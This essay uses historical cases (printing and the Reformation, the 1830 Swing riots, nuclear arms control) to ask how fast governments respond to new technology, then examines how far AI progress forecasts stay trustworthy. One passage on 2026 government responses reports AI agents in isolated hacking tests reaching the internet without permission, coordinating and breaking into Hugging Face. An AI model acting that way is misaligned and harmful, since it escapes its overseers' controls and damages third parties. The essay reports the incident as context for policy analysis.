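Johann Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450. By 1500, 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities had a press, and printers had produced nearly eight million books. Together with cheaper paper and new ink, the press cut the price of a book by about 85%. An observer in 1500 would have had little reason to expect a religious revolt, because most of the books were religious works in Latin and the Catholic Church was one of the printers' biggest customers.

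Martin Luther published his criticisms of the Church in 1517, and by 1520 his writings had sold more than 300,000 copies. His supporters' pamphlets were usually about eight pages long, so people could hide them easily and read them aloud to those who couldn't read. Transport was expensive and there was no copyright, so printers usually copied a pamphlet from another town instead of importing it. A town with its own press therefore had much better access to the new ideas. Where the reformers won, the clergy lost their privileges and the Church lost its property. The conflict lasted decades. In the Low Countries, the Habsburg rulers burned nearly 2,000 Protestants between 1523 and 1555. In 1555, the Peace of Augsburg let each German prince choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory.

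Historians have long argued over whether the printing press helped cause the Reformation. Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, compared European cities that had a press by 1500 with cities that did not. Cities with a press were less likely to turn Protestant, but printers preferred large cities and the seats of bishops, which were slower to leave the Church for other reasons. After accounting for these and other differences, Rubin found that cities with a press were more likely to have turned Protestant, at least by 1560 and 1600.

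He still could not measure everything that might matter, such as how many people could read before printing arrived. He therefore used each city's distance from Mainz as an "instrument", a factor that affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. Gutenberg's associates kept their method of casting metal type secret, so printing spread outwards from Mainz as they moved. If distance from Mainz influenced a city's religion only through printing, he could use it to estimate the effect of the press.

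| Year | Effect of a press on the chance of being Protestant, ordinary estimate | Estimate using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | no clear effect | 52.1 percentage points |
| 1560 | 9.4 points | 43.6 points |
| 1600 | 11.0 points | 28.7 points |

The gap between the columns is so large that the case for a strong effect depends on the instrument. Mainz was the seat of a powerful archbishop, so being near it could have affected religion in other ways. Rubin found that distance from Mainz did not predict where bishops sat, which cities governed themselves or how fast they grew. This is reassuring, but it can't rule out unrecorded influences. An alternative statistical method gave a negative effect for 1600 that he could not distinguish from zero. The abstract of the version published two years later (Rubin 2014) gives only the estimate for 1600, as at least 29 points.

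Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini (2021), in *A time to print, a time to reform*, added data on town clocks and again found that the press helped Protestantism spread, but this was not an independent check because Rubin was involved. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, question whether the German pattern holds in other countries. Rubin's data can't settle this, because most of the religious variation was within the Holy Roman Empire. Cities in Spain and Italy all stayed Catholic, so they could not help him estimate the effect. Even in Germany, Cologne remained Catholic despite being a leading centre of printing.

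The printing press probably sped up the early Reformation in the German lands. That gives some support to forecasts that a new information technology will weaken established authorities, but nobody could have predicted from the number of presses which authority would suffer, or when.

### From threshing machines to the Reform Act

English farm labourers threshed grain by hand in winter, separating it from its husks, and this work provided up to half of their income in that season. Andrew Meikle's threshing machine of 1786 was expensive and unreliable at first, and farmers adopted it widely only after 1810. In August 1830, after decades in which wages had barely grown, labourers in Kent began to attack the machines. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, including arson, looting and threatening letters signed with the fictional name "Captain Swing".

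Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned a machine, such as notices of farms for sale, and added machines recorded in official surveys of farming. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one.

Differences in soil help test whether threshing machines caused riots in England in 1830. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to sow on light soils. Parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830, although they had been no more peaceful than others before then. This is good evidence that machines caused some of the unrest, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In a direct comparison of parishes, each recorded machine is associated with nearly 0.4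 extra riots, while the estimate based on soil is about 6.5.

Missing records partly explain the difference between the estimates. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, but the records show machines advertised in only 36 of them. If each recorded machine stands for nine real ones, the higher estimate falls to about 0.7 riots per machine. That is still too high to take literally, because across all parishes it would imply more riots than took place. The direct comparison accounts for about 8% of the riots. A bad harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed.

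The effect of a machine was about a third as large in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. It was larger where landowners had enclosed common land on which labourers used to graze animals. Caprettini and Voth consider these comparisons only suggestive, because they could not apply the soil method to them. The comparisons do fit the experience of the telephone operators, who had other jobs to go to.

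The government first responded with force. Troops put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Fear of further unrest also affected a dispute over reforming Parliament. At most 3% of the English population could vote in parliamentary elections, and industrial cities such as Manchester had no members of their own. The Whig party, which formed a government in November 1830, wanted to give those cities seats and let more property owners vote, while the Tories opposed any reform.

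In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) tested whether the riots helped the Whigs. They compared the number of riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies with the 1831 election results, after allowing for earlier Whig support. Each extra riot raised the share of seats won by the Whigs and their allies by 0.47 percentage points. Nationally, that share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. Aidt and Franck calculate that the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1%. They call this about half of the rise, though 5.2 points out of 13.7 is closer to two-fifths.

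Two checks support Aidt and Franck's interpretation. The riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, most of which came before the riots, and riots 50 to 75 kilometres away made no clear difference. Because the riots spread along the roads, they also used walking time from the Kent village where the unrest began as an instrumental variable. This and other methods gave effects two to five times as large, enough to explain the whole Whig gain.

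Together, the studies trace a path from threshing machines to a constitutional change, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. On the low estimates, recorded threshing machines account for 8% of the riots and the riots account for two-fifths of the Whig gain, so the machines account for about 3% of the gain. On the high estimates, they account for all of it.

The path is also weaker at a second point, the vote in Parliament. The House of Commons had passed the reform bill by 302 votes to 301 in March 1831, before the election. Aidt and Franck found in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* that rural riots had no measurable influence on how members voted. Violence in towns had some influence, but petitions and peaceful meetings had more. Rural riots may have swayed voters more than members because voters lived near the riots, whereas most members lived outside their constituencies.

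The House of Lords rejected the bill that autumn. It became law in June 1832, after riots in the industrial cities and the king's promise to create enough new lords to pass it. The electorate roughly doubled, to between 4% and 6% of the English population, but farm labourers still could not vote. Charles Grey, the prime minister, had described his aim as "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow". The quick response therefore addressed the fears of property owners but did nothing about the labourers' loss of winter work.

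### Nuclear weapons

Governments had much less time to respond to nuclear weapons, but they also recognised the danger much sooner.

| Date | Event | Time since Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| December 1938 | Chemists in Germany discover fission | |
| July 1945 | The United States tests the first bomb | |
| June 1946 | The United States presents the Baruch Plan | 10 months |
| December 1946 | A United Nations commission approves the plan without Soviet support | 17 months |
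| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb | 4 years |
| August 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign a partial test ban | 18 years |
| July 1968 | States begin to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty | almost 23 years |

The Baruch Plan would have given an international authority control of dangerous nuclear work everywhere, from uranium mines to reactors. The authority would have inspected every country, and no state could have vetoed punishment of a violator. The United States offered to give up its bombs once this system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and objected to losing its veto. Each side preferred the order that would leave it safer if the other cheated. The Soviet Union was also already working on its own bomb.

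Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied these negotiations for lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They found that a dangerous new technology can win broad support for radical international control, but that the support may be weak or cynical. Secrecy probably made cooperation harder. Public opinion favoured cooperation but was badly informed and easy to manipulate. They describe the policymaking of the period as closer to muddling through than to a clear strategy.

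The early failure shows that governments can propose a plan quickly and still take much longer to agree on one. American officials needed only ten months to produce a detailed plan, and more time for analysis would not have removed the distrust. Both governments became more willing to compromise after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war in October 1962. Within nine months they had agreed on an emergency communications link, and negotiators in Moscow had settled the text of the test ban in ten days. Diplomats had done much of the preparatory work in talks since the 1950s. The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

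The later treaties were incomplete, but they may have mattered a great deal. In March 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but fewer than ten did. Nobody can say how much of the difference came from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since alliances, costs and pressure from the superpowers also discouraged countries from building bombs. Still, forecasters who extrapolated the spread of the technology without allowing for a political response would have greatly overestimated the number of countries with nuclear weapons.

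Nuclear history is an unusual guide to AI. Governments paid for the bomb, owned every copy and knew what it could do before anyone else did. Making the material for a bomb required large plants that inspectors could count. Private companies lead AI development and can copy a finished system in minutes, although the chips that run it can be counted. In *Making sense of the AI revolution*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, Iskander Rehman notes that nuclear technology has no equivalent of the alignment problem, the difficulty of keeping a highly capable system's aims compatible with those of the people it is supposed to serve. These differences mostly make AI harder to control, although a state that limits a commercial technology gives up less security than one that surrenders its only deterrent, which makes control easier.

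### A century of change in ten years

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use the same history in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* to illustrate what a takeoff might do to politics. They ask readers to imagine all the technological and political developments from 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The table applies this tenfold acceleration to the nuclear case.

| Interval | Actual length | At ten times the speed |
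|---|---|---|
| Discovery of fission to first bomb test | 6.6 years | 8 months |
| Hiroshima to the partial test ban | 18 years | 22 months |
| Kennedy learning of the missiles in Cuba to his public response | 6 days | 14 hours |
| The whole Cuban missile crisis | 13 days | 31 hours |

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about the case in which technology speeds up but people do not. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. They compare the uneven speedup to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The nuclear test ban would still take 18 years, but in that time technology would advance by as much as it previously did in 180.

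The Cuban missile crisis supports the concern that haste makes decisions worse. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the discussions, later wrote that if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a much riskier course. Fixed schedules also cause trouble. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US medicines regulator had to give 15 days' public notice before its advisers could meet to discuss a vaccine. If technology changed at ten times its present pace, five months' worth of change at today's rate would happen during those 15 days.

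The three cases suggest that most of the delay in past responses was not time people needed to think, so institutions might not always fail. Grey's government took 19 months to get its reform through Parliament, largely because opponents could block it. The nuclear powers waited 17 years for a crisis and then acted within nine months. When a shock removes the opposition, institutions can move faster than their average record implies. But a shock large enough to do this may also be too destructive to recover from, and governments that respond quickly may adopt whatever plan is ready.

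AI could shorten some of the delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest building AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and policy advice before an intelligence explosion starts. A tool that drafted laws instantly would have done little for Grey, whose problem was the House of Lords, but one that helped rivals verify each other's promises could have been more useful to the test ban negotiators. MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect human brains and institutional timetables to limit how fast good decisions can be made.

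How well defences keep up with attacks will also vary by field. Chan and colleagues expect attacks and defences in computer security to speed up together, because AI systems can carry out both. In biology, AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while health workers have to give a vaccine to one person at a time. Because an intelligence explosion would move too fast for normal policymaking, Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them when the evidence justifies it.

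### Government responses in 2026

An early test of how fast governments react to AI came in July 2026. OpenAI was running about 1,200 AI agents in supposedly isolated tests of their hacking ability. As Chan and colleagues describe, the agents got onto the internet without permission, coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some AI companies later paused training or called for a slower pace, and within three months the American and Chinese governments had announced new measures. European legal powers, in preparation for years, took effect in the same period.

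| Response | Date | Whom it covers | How governments can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2026 | Developers that offer such models in the EU | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US–China dialogue | 25 September 2026 | The two governments | No binding limits, but a channel for AI incidents |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | No legal means |

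*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes an accord in which the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. In early October, President Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", but this did not make the companies' promises legally binding.

The dialogue with China resembles the 1963 emergency link more than the test ban. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the next exchange was due by November. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It would not slow AI research, and neither government has agreed to let the other inspect its companies.

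The EU's powers are the strongest of the three and took by far the longest. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than five years before it could fine the developers of general-purpose models. The original draft had no specific rules for such models, and lawmakers added them while the bill was going through. An amendment in July postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as AI in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

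All three responses could miss the start of an intelligence explosion, which would probably begin with systems that companies use in their own research before selling them. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either cover this internal use inadequately or do not specify what companies must report. They recommend standard, independently checked reports on how much AI research is automated and how fast that research is progressing. Without such reports, a government might not know when to use the measures it had prepared.

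These lags matter for the sample question about a tenfold pace, because governments might restrain AI research before 2030. The European record suggests that a new law started from scratch would come too late. The Reform Act and the test ban suggest that a frightened government can act within months or a couple of years, especially if a plan already exists. A binding international limit before 2030 therefore looks unlikely without a severe incident, but if such an incident occurs, a forecaster should sharply raise the probability of a limit.

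## How far ahead a forecast can be trusted

A government limit could stop an acceleration at any time, and nobody could predict it from a graph of AI progress. Forecasts also fail when nobody intervenes, because small errors grow. The forecast horizon, which is how far ahead a forecast stays accurate enough to use, depends on how fast the errors grow and how much error the user can accept. A buyer of solar panels may need to know next year's price to within 20%, while a government deciding whether to prepare for an intelligence explosion could use a much wider range.

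### Steady trends

Costs that fall at a roughly constant rate are the easiest to forecast. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested forecasts for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and milk, by "hindcasting". They made each forecast using only data from before a chosen past date, then compared it with what followed. They usually took the average yearly change over the previous five years and extended it for up to 20 years, making 6,391 forecasts in all.

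Their model assumes that a technology's cost changes each year by its usual percentage plus a random shock. The next year starts from wherever the shock left the cost, so the shocks accumulate. If the forecaster estimates the usual change from m years of data and looks τ (tau) years ahead, the average squared error is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the accumulating shocks, and the second comes from the error in the estimated rate, which the forecaster repeats for every year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so if a forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back, the error in the rate matters more than future shocks. With five years of data, the typical error after 20 years is about nine times the error after one year. With 16 years of data, it is about six and a half times.

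The hindcast errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the larger errors to a tendency for good years to follow good years and bad years to follow bad ones. The table applies their corrected formula to solar panels, using 33 yearly changes up to 2013, when a panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity.

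| Years ahead | Middle forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.00 |
| 5 | $0.50 | $0.20 to $1.25 |
| 10 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.26 |
| 17 (2030) | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 |

Solar panels had become about 10% cheaper every year since 1980, yet the model gives a 5% chance that they will cost more in 2030 than in 2013. If we call a forecast range usable while its top is no more than ten times its bottom, solar panel forecasts are usable for about seven years ahead.

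These results probably make trend extrapolation look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which ones to drop. Progress also tended to be slower than forecast at the longest horizons, although few records were long enough to test this.

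Fast-improving technologies were also harder to predict. The cost of milk fell by about 2% a year and typically deviated from that trend by about 2%. The cost of DNA sequencing more than halved in an average year, and its typical deviation was as large as the trend. If AI follows the same pattern, its rapid progress is a reason to give forecasts wider ranges.

Switching to a different trend does little to reduce forecast errors. Wright's law relates a product's cost to the total number of units made so far, rather than to the date. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the errors from Wright's law and from ordinary trend extrapolation nearly always had the same sign and a similar size. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

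### Exponential growth at an uncertain rate

The record of AI time horizons is much shorter than that of solar panels, and the growth rate depends on the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives doubling times for three periods. The last column shows the time horizon each doubling time would give two years after Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model with a time horizon of 320 minutes.

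| Models used | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Projected time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 13-fold | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 48-fold | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | about 300-fold | 1,610 hours |

The slowest rate leads to tasks of just under two working weeks (at 40 hours a week), and the fastest to tasks of 40 weeks. All three rates come from the same evaluator and mostly the same models.

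There is a reasonable case for each period. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, longer records gave better forecasts, which favours the trend since 2019. But a long record helps only while the cause of progress stays the same. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) attributes part of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Developers could expand this training quickly because it began as a small part of their spending on computing power. That becomes harder once it makes up a sizeable share, so the post predicts that slower growth will return in 2026 or 2027.

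Even a forecaster who settles on one period is left with a wide range. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which implies 23-fold to 113-fold growth in two years. The choice of test tasks matters about as much. With its previous set of tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days for the same period, or 21-fold growth in two years. The new set more than doubled the projection, mainly because METR's estimates for old models fell and those for recent models rose. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others take.

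The fastest and slowest projections differ by a factor of two after about five months, by a factor of ten after 18 months and by a factor of 23 after two years. By the standard that gives solar panels a forecast horizon of seven years, the horizon here is therefore about 18 months. Even that is generous, because the three rates don't cover every possibility and the trend could also speed up or slow down.

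### An accelerating loop near its threshold

Errors grow differently when progress itself speeds progress up. The following calculation is an illustration with convenient numbers, not a forecast. Suppose AI systems have taken over all AI research, and the growth rate of software, g, depends on the software level:

g = g₀ × (software level)^s

Here g₀ is the growth rate at the start, when the software level is 1, and s sets how strongly better software speeds up further progress. In the model of Chan and colleagues, s is λ − β. The value 1 ÷ g then falls by s every year, so

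g(t) = g₀ ÷ (1 − s × g₀ × t)

and the pace reaches ten times its starting value after 0.9 ÷ (s × g₀) years. The table takes g₀ as 1.1 a year, which means that software efficiency triples in a year if nothing accelerates.

| s | Pace after six months | Software level after one year | Software level after two years | Time to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.28 times the start | 4.3 | 200 | 2.0 years |
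| 0.2 | 1.12 | 3.5 | 18 | 4.1 years |
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 3.2 | 12 | 8.2 years |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 9.0 | never |
| −0.1 | 0.95 | 2.8 | 7.3 | never |

The highest software level in the table is only about one and a half times the lowest after one year, but 27 times the lowest after two. A forecaster who was right for the whole first year could therefore be badly wrong by the end of the second.

When s is near zero, a small error in estimating it can change whether a forecast predicts the event at all. After six months, the pace is 6% above its starting value if s is 0.1 and 5% below it if s is −0.1, a difference too small for anyone to measure in AI progress. Yet the pace reaches ten times its starting value in about eight years in the first case and never does in the second. Forecasters are in roughly this position now, because s is above zero only when r is above 1, and published estimates of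 r fall on both sides of 1.

The starting rate also matters, but less. Chan and colleagues assume that software's first doubling takes 4.5 months, which makes g₀ about 1.85 and shortens all the times in the last column by about two-fifths. A different starting rate would therefore change a forecaster's date, but it can't change a "never" to a date.

For the sample question about a tenfold pace by the end of 2029, a positive s may not be enough for a "yes". The pace has to reach tenfold by the end of 2028 to leave time for the two six-month test periods suggested earlier. If full automation came at the start of 2027 and g₀ were 1.1, s would have to be at least 0.41. Because a small difference in s can change the answer, the forecast has to be a probability averaged over the plausible values.

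### What epidemics showed about thresholds

An epidemic is also a feedback loop with a threshold, because it grows only while each infected person infects more than one other on average. Unlike an AI takeoff, epidemics have happened many times, and researchers have checked forecasts of them against the results. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, asked whether anyone could have predicted when the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain would start to decline.

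One study took a standard model of infection, added a group for people in lockdown, and fitted it to official figures up to 29 March 2020, about two and a half weeks after schools closed. The model matched the past closely, but many combinations of infection rate and lockdown strength did so about equally well. The lockdown brought the epidemic to a peak in 26% of these combinations and only slowed its growth in the rest.

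The peak came around 18 April. That doesn't make 26% a bad forecast, since events with that probability happen about a quarter of the time. Spain had also closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the figures ended, and the forecast assumed that conditions wouldn't change. A forecast of AI progress that assumes policy won't change can go out of date just as quickly.

The most useful finding for AI is that the epidemic curve bent whether or not the lockdown was strong enough to eventually stop the epidemic. A lockdown that is slightly too weak still slows the spread at first, so people who saw the bend could not tell from it whether the epidemic was under control.

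Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues generated perfect data from their own model, with a lockdown too weak to work, then fitted the model to the growth phase. They still got a wide range of possible paths and a 3% chance that the lockdown would succeed. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

Even after the peak, the figures diverged from the most likely forecast within about two weeks. Three weeks past the peak, the model's forecast of when the number of confirmed cases would fall below 1,000 was still uncertain by about three months.

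Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States lost accuracy more gradually. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, Cramer and colleagues (2022) found that errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead. Deaths follow infections by several weeks, so some of the next month's deaths will come from infections that have already happened. A forecast that combined the individual models was also more consistently accurate than the models themselves.

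Epidemiologists understood their feedback loop far better than AI researchers understand theirs. They could count cases daily, knew how infection spreads, and had a century of earlier epidemics to study. Forecasters are therefore unlikely to date the turning point of an intelligence explosion more reliably than epidemiologists could date that of an epidemic. Castro and colleagues recommend giving probabilities for different outcomes, which forecasters can do even when they can't predict a precise date.

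### Telling an exponential from an S-curve

Epidemics eventually run out of people to infect, so the total number of cases follows an S-curve. Ord writes the simplest S-curve as exponential growth with one extra term:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/C

C is the ceiling. While A is far below C, the second term is tiny, so growth is almost exactly exponential. The next table compares three quantities that start at 1 and would double every year without a ceiling.

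| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

At year 3, one of these quantities has covered 7.5% of the distance to its ceiling but is only 6% below the exponential. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which is too wide to reveal a 6% gap. By the time the gap is obvious, at year 7, the quantity is past the halfway point and little growth is left to forecast.

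This explains how Kurzweil and Modis could draw opposite conclusions from the same history. Kurzweil expects a new S-curve to take over from each old one, while Modis sees a single large one. More data of the same kind can't settle the disagreement until the levelling off is well under way, and even then Kurzweil can reply that the next curve is about to begin. That reply makes his view hard to refute, whereas Modis would be wrong if growth passed the ceiling he predicts.

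Modis's 72% ceiling for internet use was too low, even though he had only a narrow range of ceilings to choose from because internet use can't exceed 100%. AI capability has no agreed maximum, and a forecaster who fits an S-curve to it has to estimate the ceiling from data that barely depend on it.

A ceiling on growth is more useful to a forecaster when there is a separate reason to expect it than when it comes only from fitting a curve to data. According to the argument about reinforcement learning, for example, growth should slow within a specific period because developers can't keep multiplying one of the inputs. If growth hasn't slowed by the end of 2027, forecasters will learn that either the argument was wrong or something else replaced the lost growth.

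How high a ceiling is also matters more than whether there is one. Ord points out that a hyperbolic curve could fit AI progress only briefly and still cover an enormous range of capability before it fails. The sample question requires a tenfold pace for one year, which a ceiling three times above the present level would almost certainly prevent but one a million times above it would not.

### How forecasts of AI have done

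The best test of long-range AI forecasts comes from a tournament in 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By the time of the report, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

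| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results had been independent, the experts' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four happened, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 30,000. But they were not independent, since anyone who underestimated language models in general would miss on all four. The misses are therefore closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

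The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million. What happened in AI is therefore not a good reason to correct every technology forecast upwards.

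Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was a good deal more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. The result supports trend extrapolation for the next few years, but it provides little evidence about a takeoff, in which the trend would change.

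Forecasts for a single year have been better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in its survey for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI.

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. When the project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had run at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a milestone two years into the scenario would take three years to reach. The delay could be longer, because the later milestones depend on progress accelerating, which the slower start might also postpone.

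A newer panel shows that forecasters can underestimate the pace of progress on tests and still expect human-level AI to be far off. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists answered questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026. One was about the longest task that a model would complete with 80% success on METR's tests by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, which implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's slowest trend. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

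The experts forecast that AI will reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks in 2030. Going from an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours to one of eight hours takes fewer than one and a half doublings. If the 80% horizon grows at the rates METR found for the 50% horizon, that increase would take between four and nine months, and AI would reach eight hours between September 2026 and early 2027. A forecast of 2030 makes sense only if growth slows sharply or METR runs out of suitable tasks.

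The same experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, their median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Their definition requires a system to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI could easily do well on software tasks years before it meets that definition, so one benchmark beaten earlier than expected is only a modest reason to predict an earlier date. Repeated early results should count for more.

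A panel's median forecast also leaves out most of what its members believe. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If variation means variance, a range for the whole panel should be about 1.4 times as wide as a typical member's own range. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, for example, the median forecasts for benchmarks were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of a set of hard programming problems by 2030.

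The 2022 tournament did not show whose long-range forecasts to trust. Participants who were more accurate on the short-term questions did not differ consistently from the others in their views on the risk of human extinction or other disasters by 2100. If someone has predicted benchmarks well for three years, that is a reason to trust their benchmark forecasts, but nobody has yet shown that the skill carries over to forecasting a takeoff.

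AI systems may soon make many of these forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a margin too small to distinguish from luck. A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* warns that nobody knows how well the AI systems' success extends to more unusual questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse. Most useful questions about a takeoff are conditional because they ask what will happen if AI research is automated.

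### Scoring a range

A forecast given as a range needs a scoring rule that rewards neither false precision nor a range so wide that it can't fail. Statisticians often use the interval score. The forecaster gives a 20th and an 80th percentile, so the result should fall below the range 20% of the time and above it 20% of the time. The score is the width of the range plus five times the distance by which the result misses it, and lower scores are better.

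With a multiplier of five, forecasters get their best expected score by setting the top of the range at their true 80th percentile. Raising the top by one unit always loses one point, but it saves up to five points when the result is higher still. Raising it therefore helps on average only while the chance of a higher result is above one in five, and that chance falls to one in five at the 80th percentile.

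When a quantity grows exponentially, it is better to measure the width of a forecast range in doublings than in hours, so that a miss by a factor of two counts the same at any level. The table shows how three ranges for METR's 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 would score under two hypothetical results.

| Range | Width in doublings | Score if the result is 30 hours | Score if the result is 120 hours |
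|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 40 hours | 1.4 | 1.4 | 9.3 |
| 10 to 100 hours | 3.3 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 2 to 500 hours | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

A narrow forecast range scores best if the outcome falls inside it and worst if it doesn't. A range wide enough never to be wrong always scores badly. One result can't show which forecaster was better calibrated, so the scores need to cover many questions, preferably on subjects that don't all depend on the same AI models.

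### When to revise

In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher explains how she made the forecast of 15 to 40 hours in January 2026, with a median of 24 hours. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 by December. She set her estimate a little above the trend because recent progress might have been faster.

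In mid-February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Growth at METR's three doubling times would bring that to about 37, 65 or 147 hours by the end of the year. One forecaster's 80th percentile for the year was now roughly what the slowest trend would produce. She raised her estimate to over 100 hours, with ten months left in the year.

The new measurement was weak evidence by itself because its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from 5.3 hours, the slowest trend would reach only about 16 hours by December, near the bottom of her original range. But she also knew that the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once, and that AI agents had built a web browser and other large programs from detailed specifications. Both facts made the higher reading more believable. She was right to revise her forecast, though a forecaster who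 relied only on METR's number should probably have revised less.

She also doubted whether the time horizon would keep its meaning as a measure. A one-hour task is hard to divide among several people, but a project that takes one person a year can usually be split into smaller jobs. An AI system that could handle tasks of about 80 hours might manage many much longer projects by splitting them up. Its time horizon would rise sharply without a matching increase in ability. When the meaning of a measure changes like this, the forecaster should restate the question before changing the probability.

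Other people's opinions are a weaker reason to revise a forecast. In January she estimated a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year. Several other forecasters, including some who generally expected faster progress than she did, told her this was rather high, and she began to doubt her estimate. After the February results, she again thought 10% was about right.

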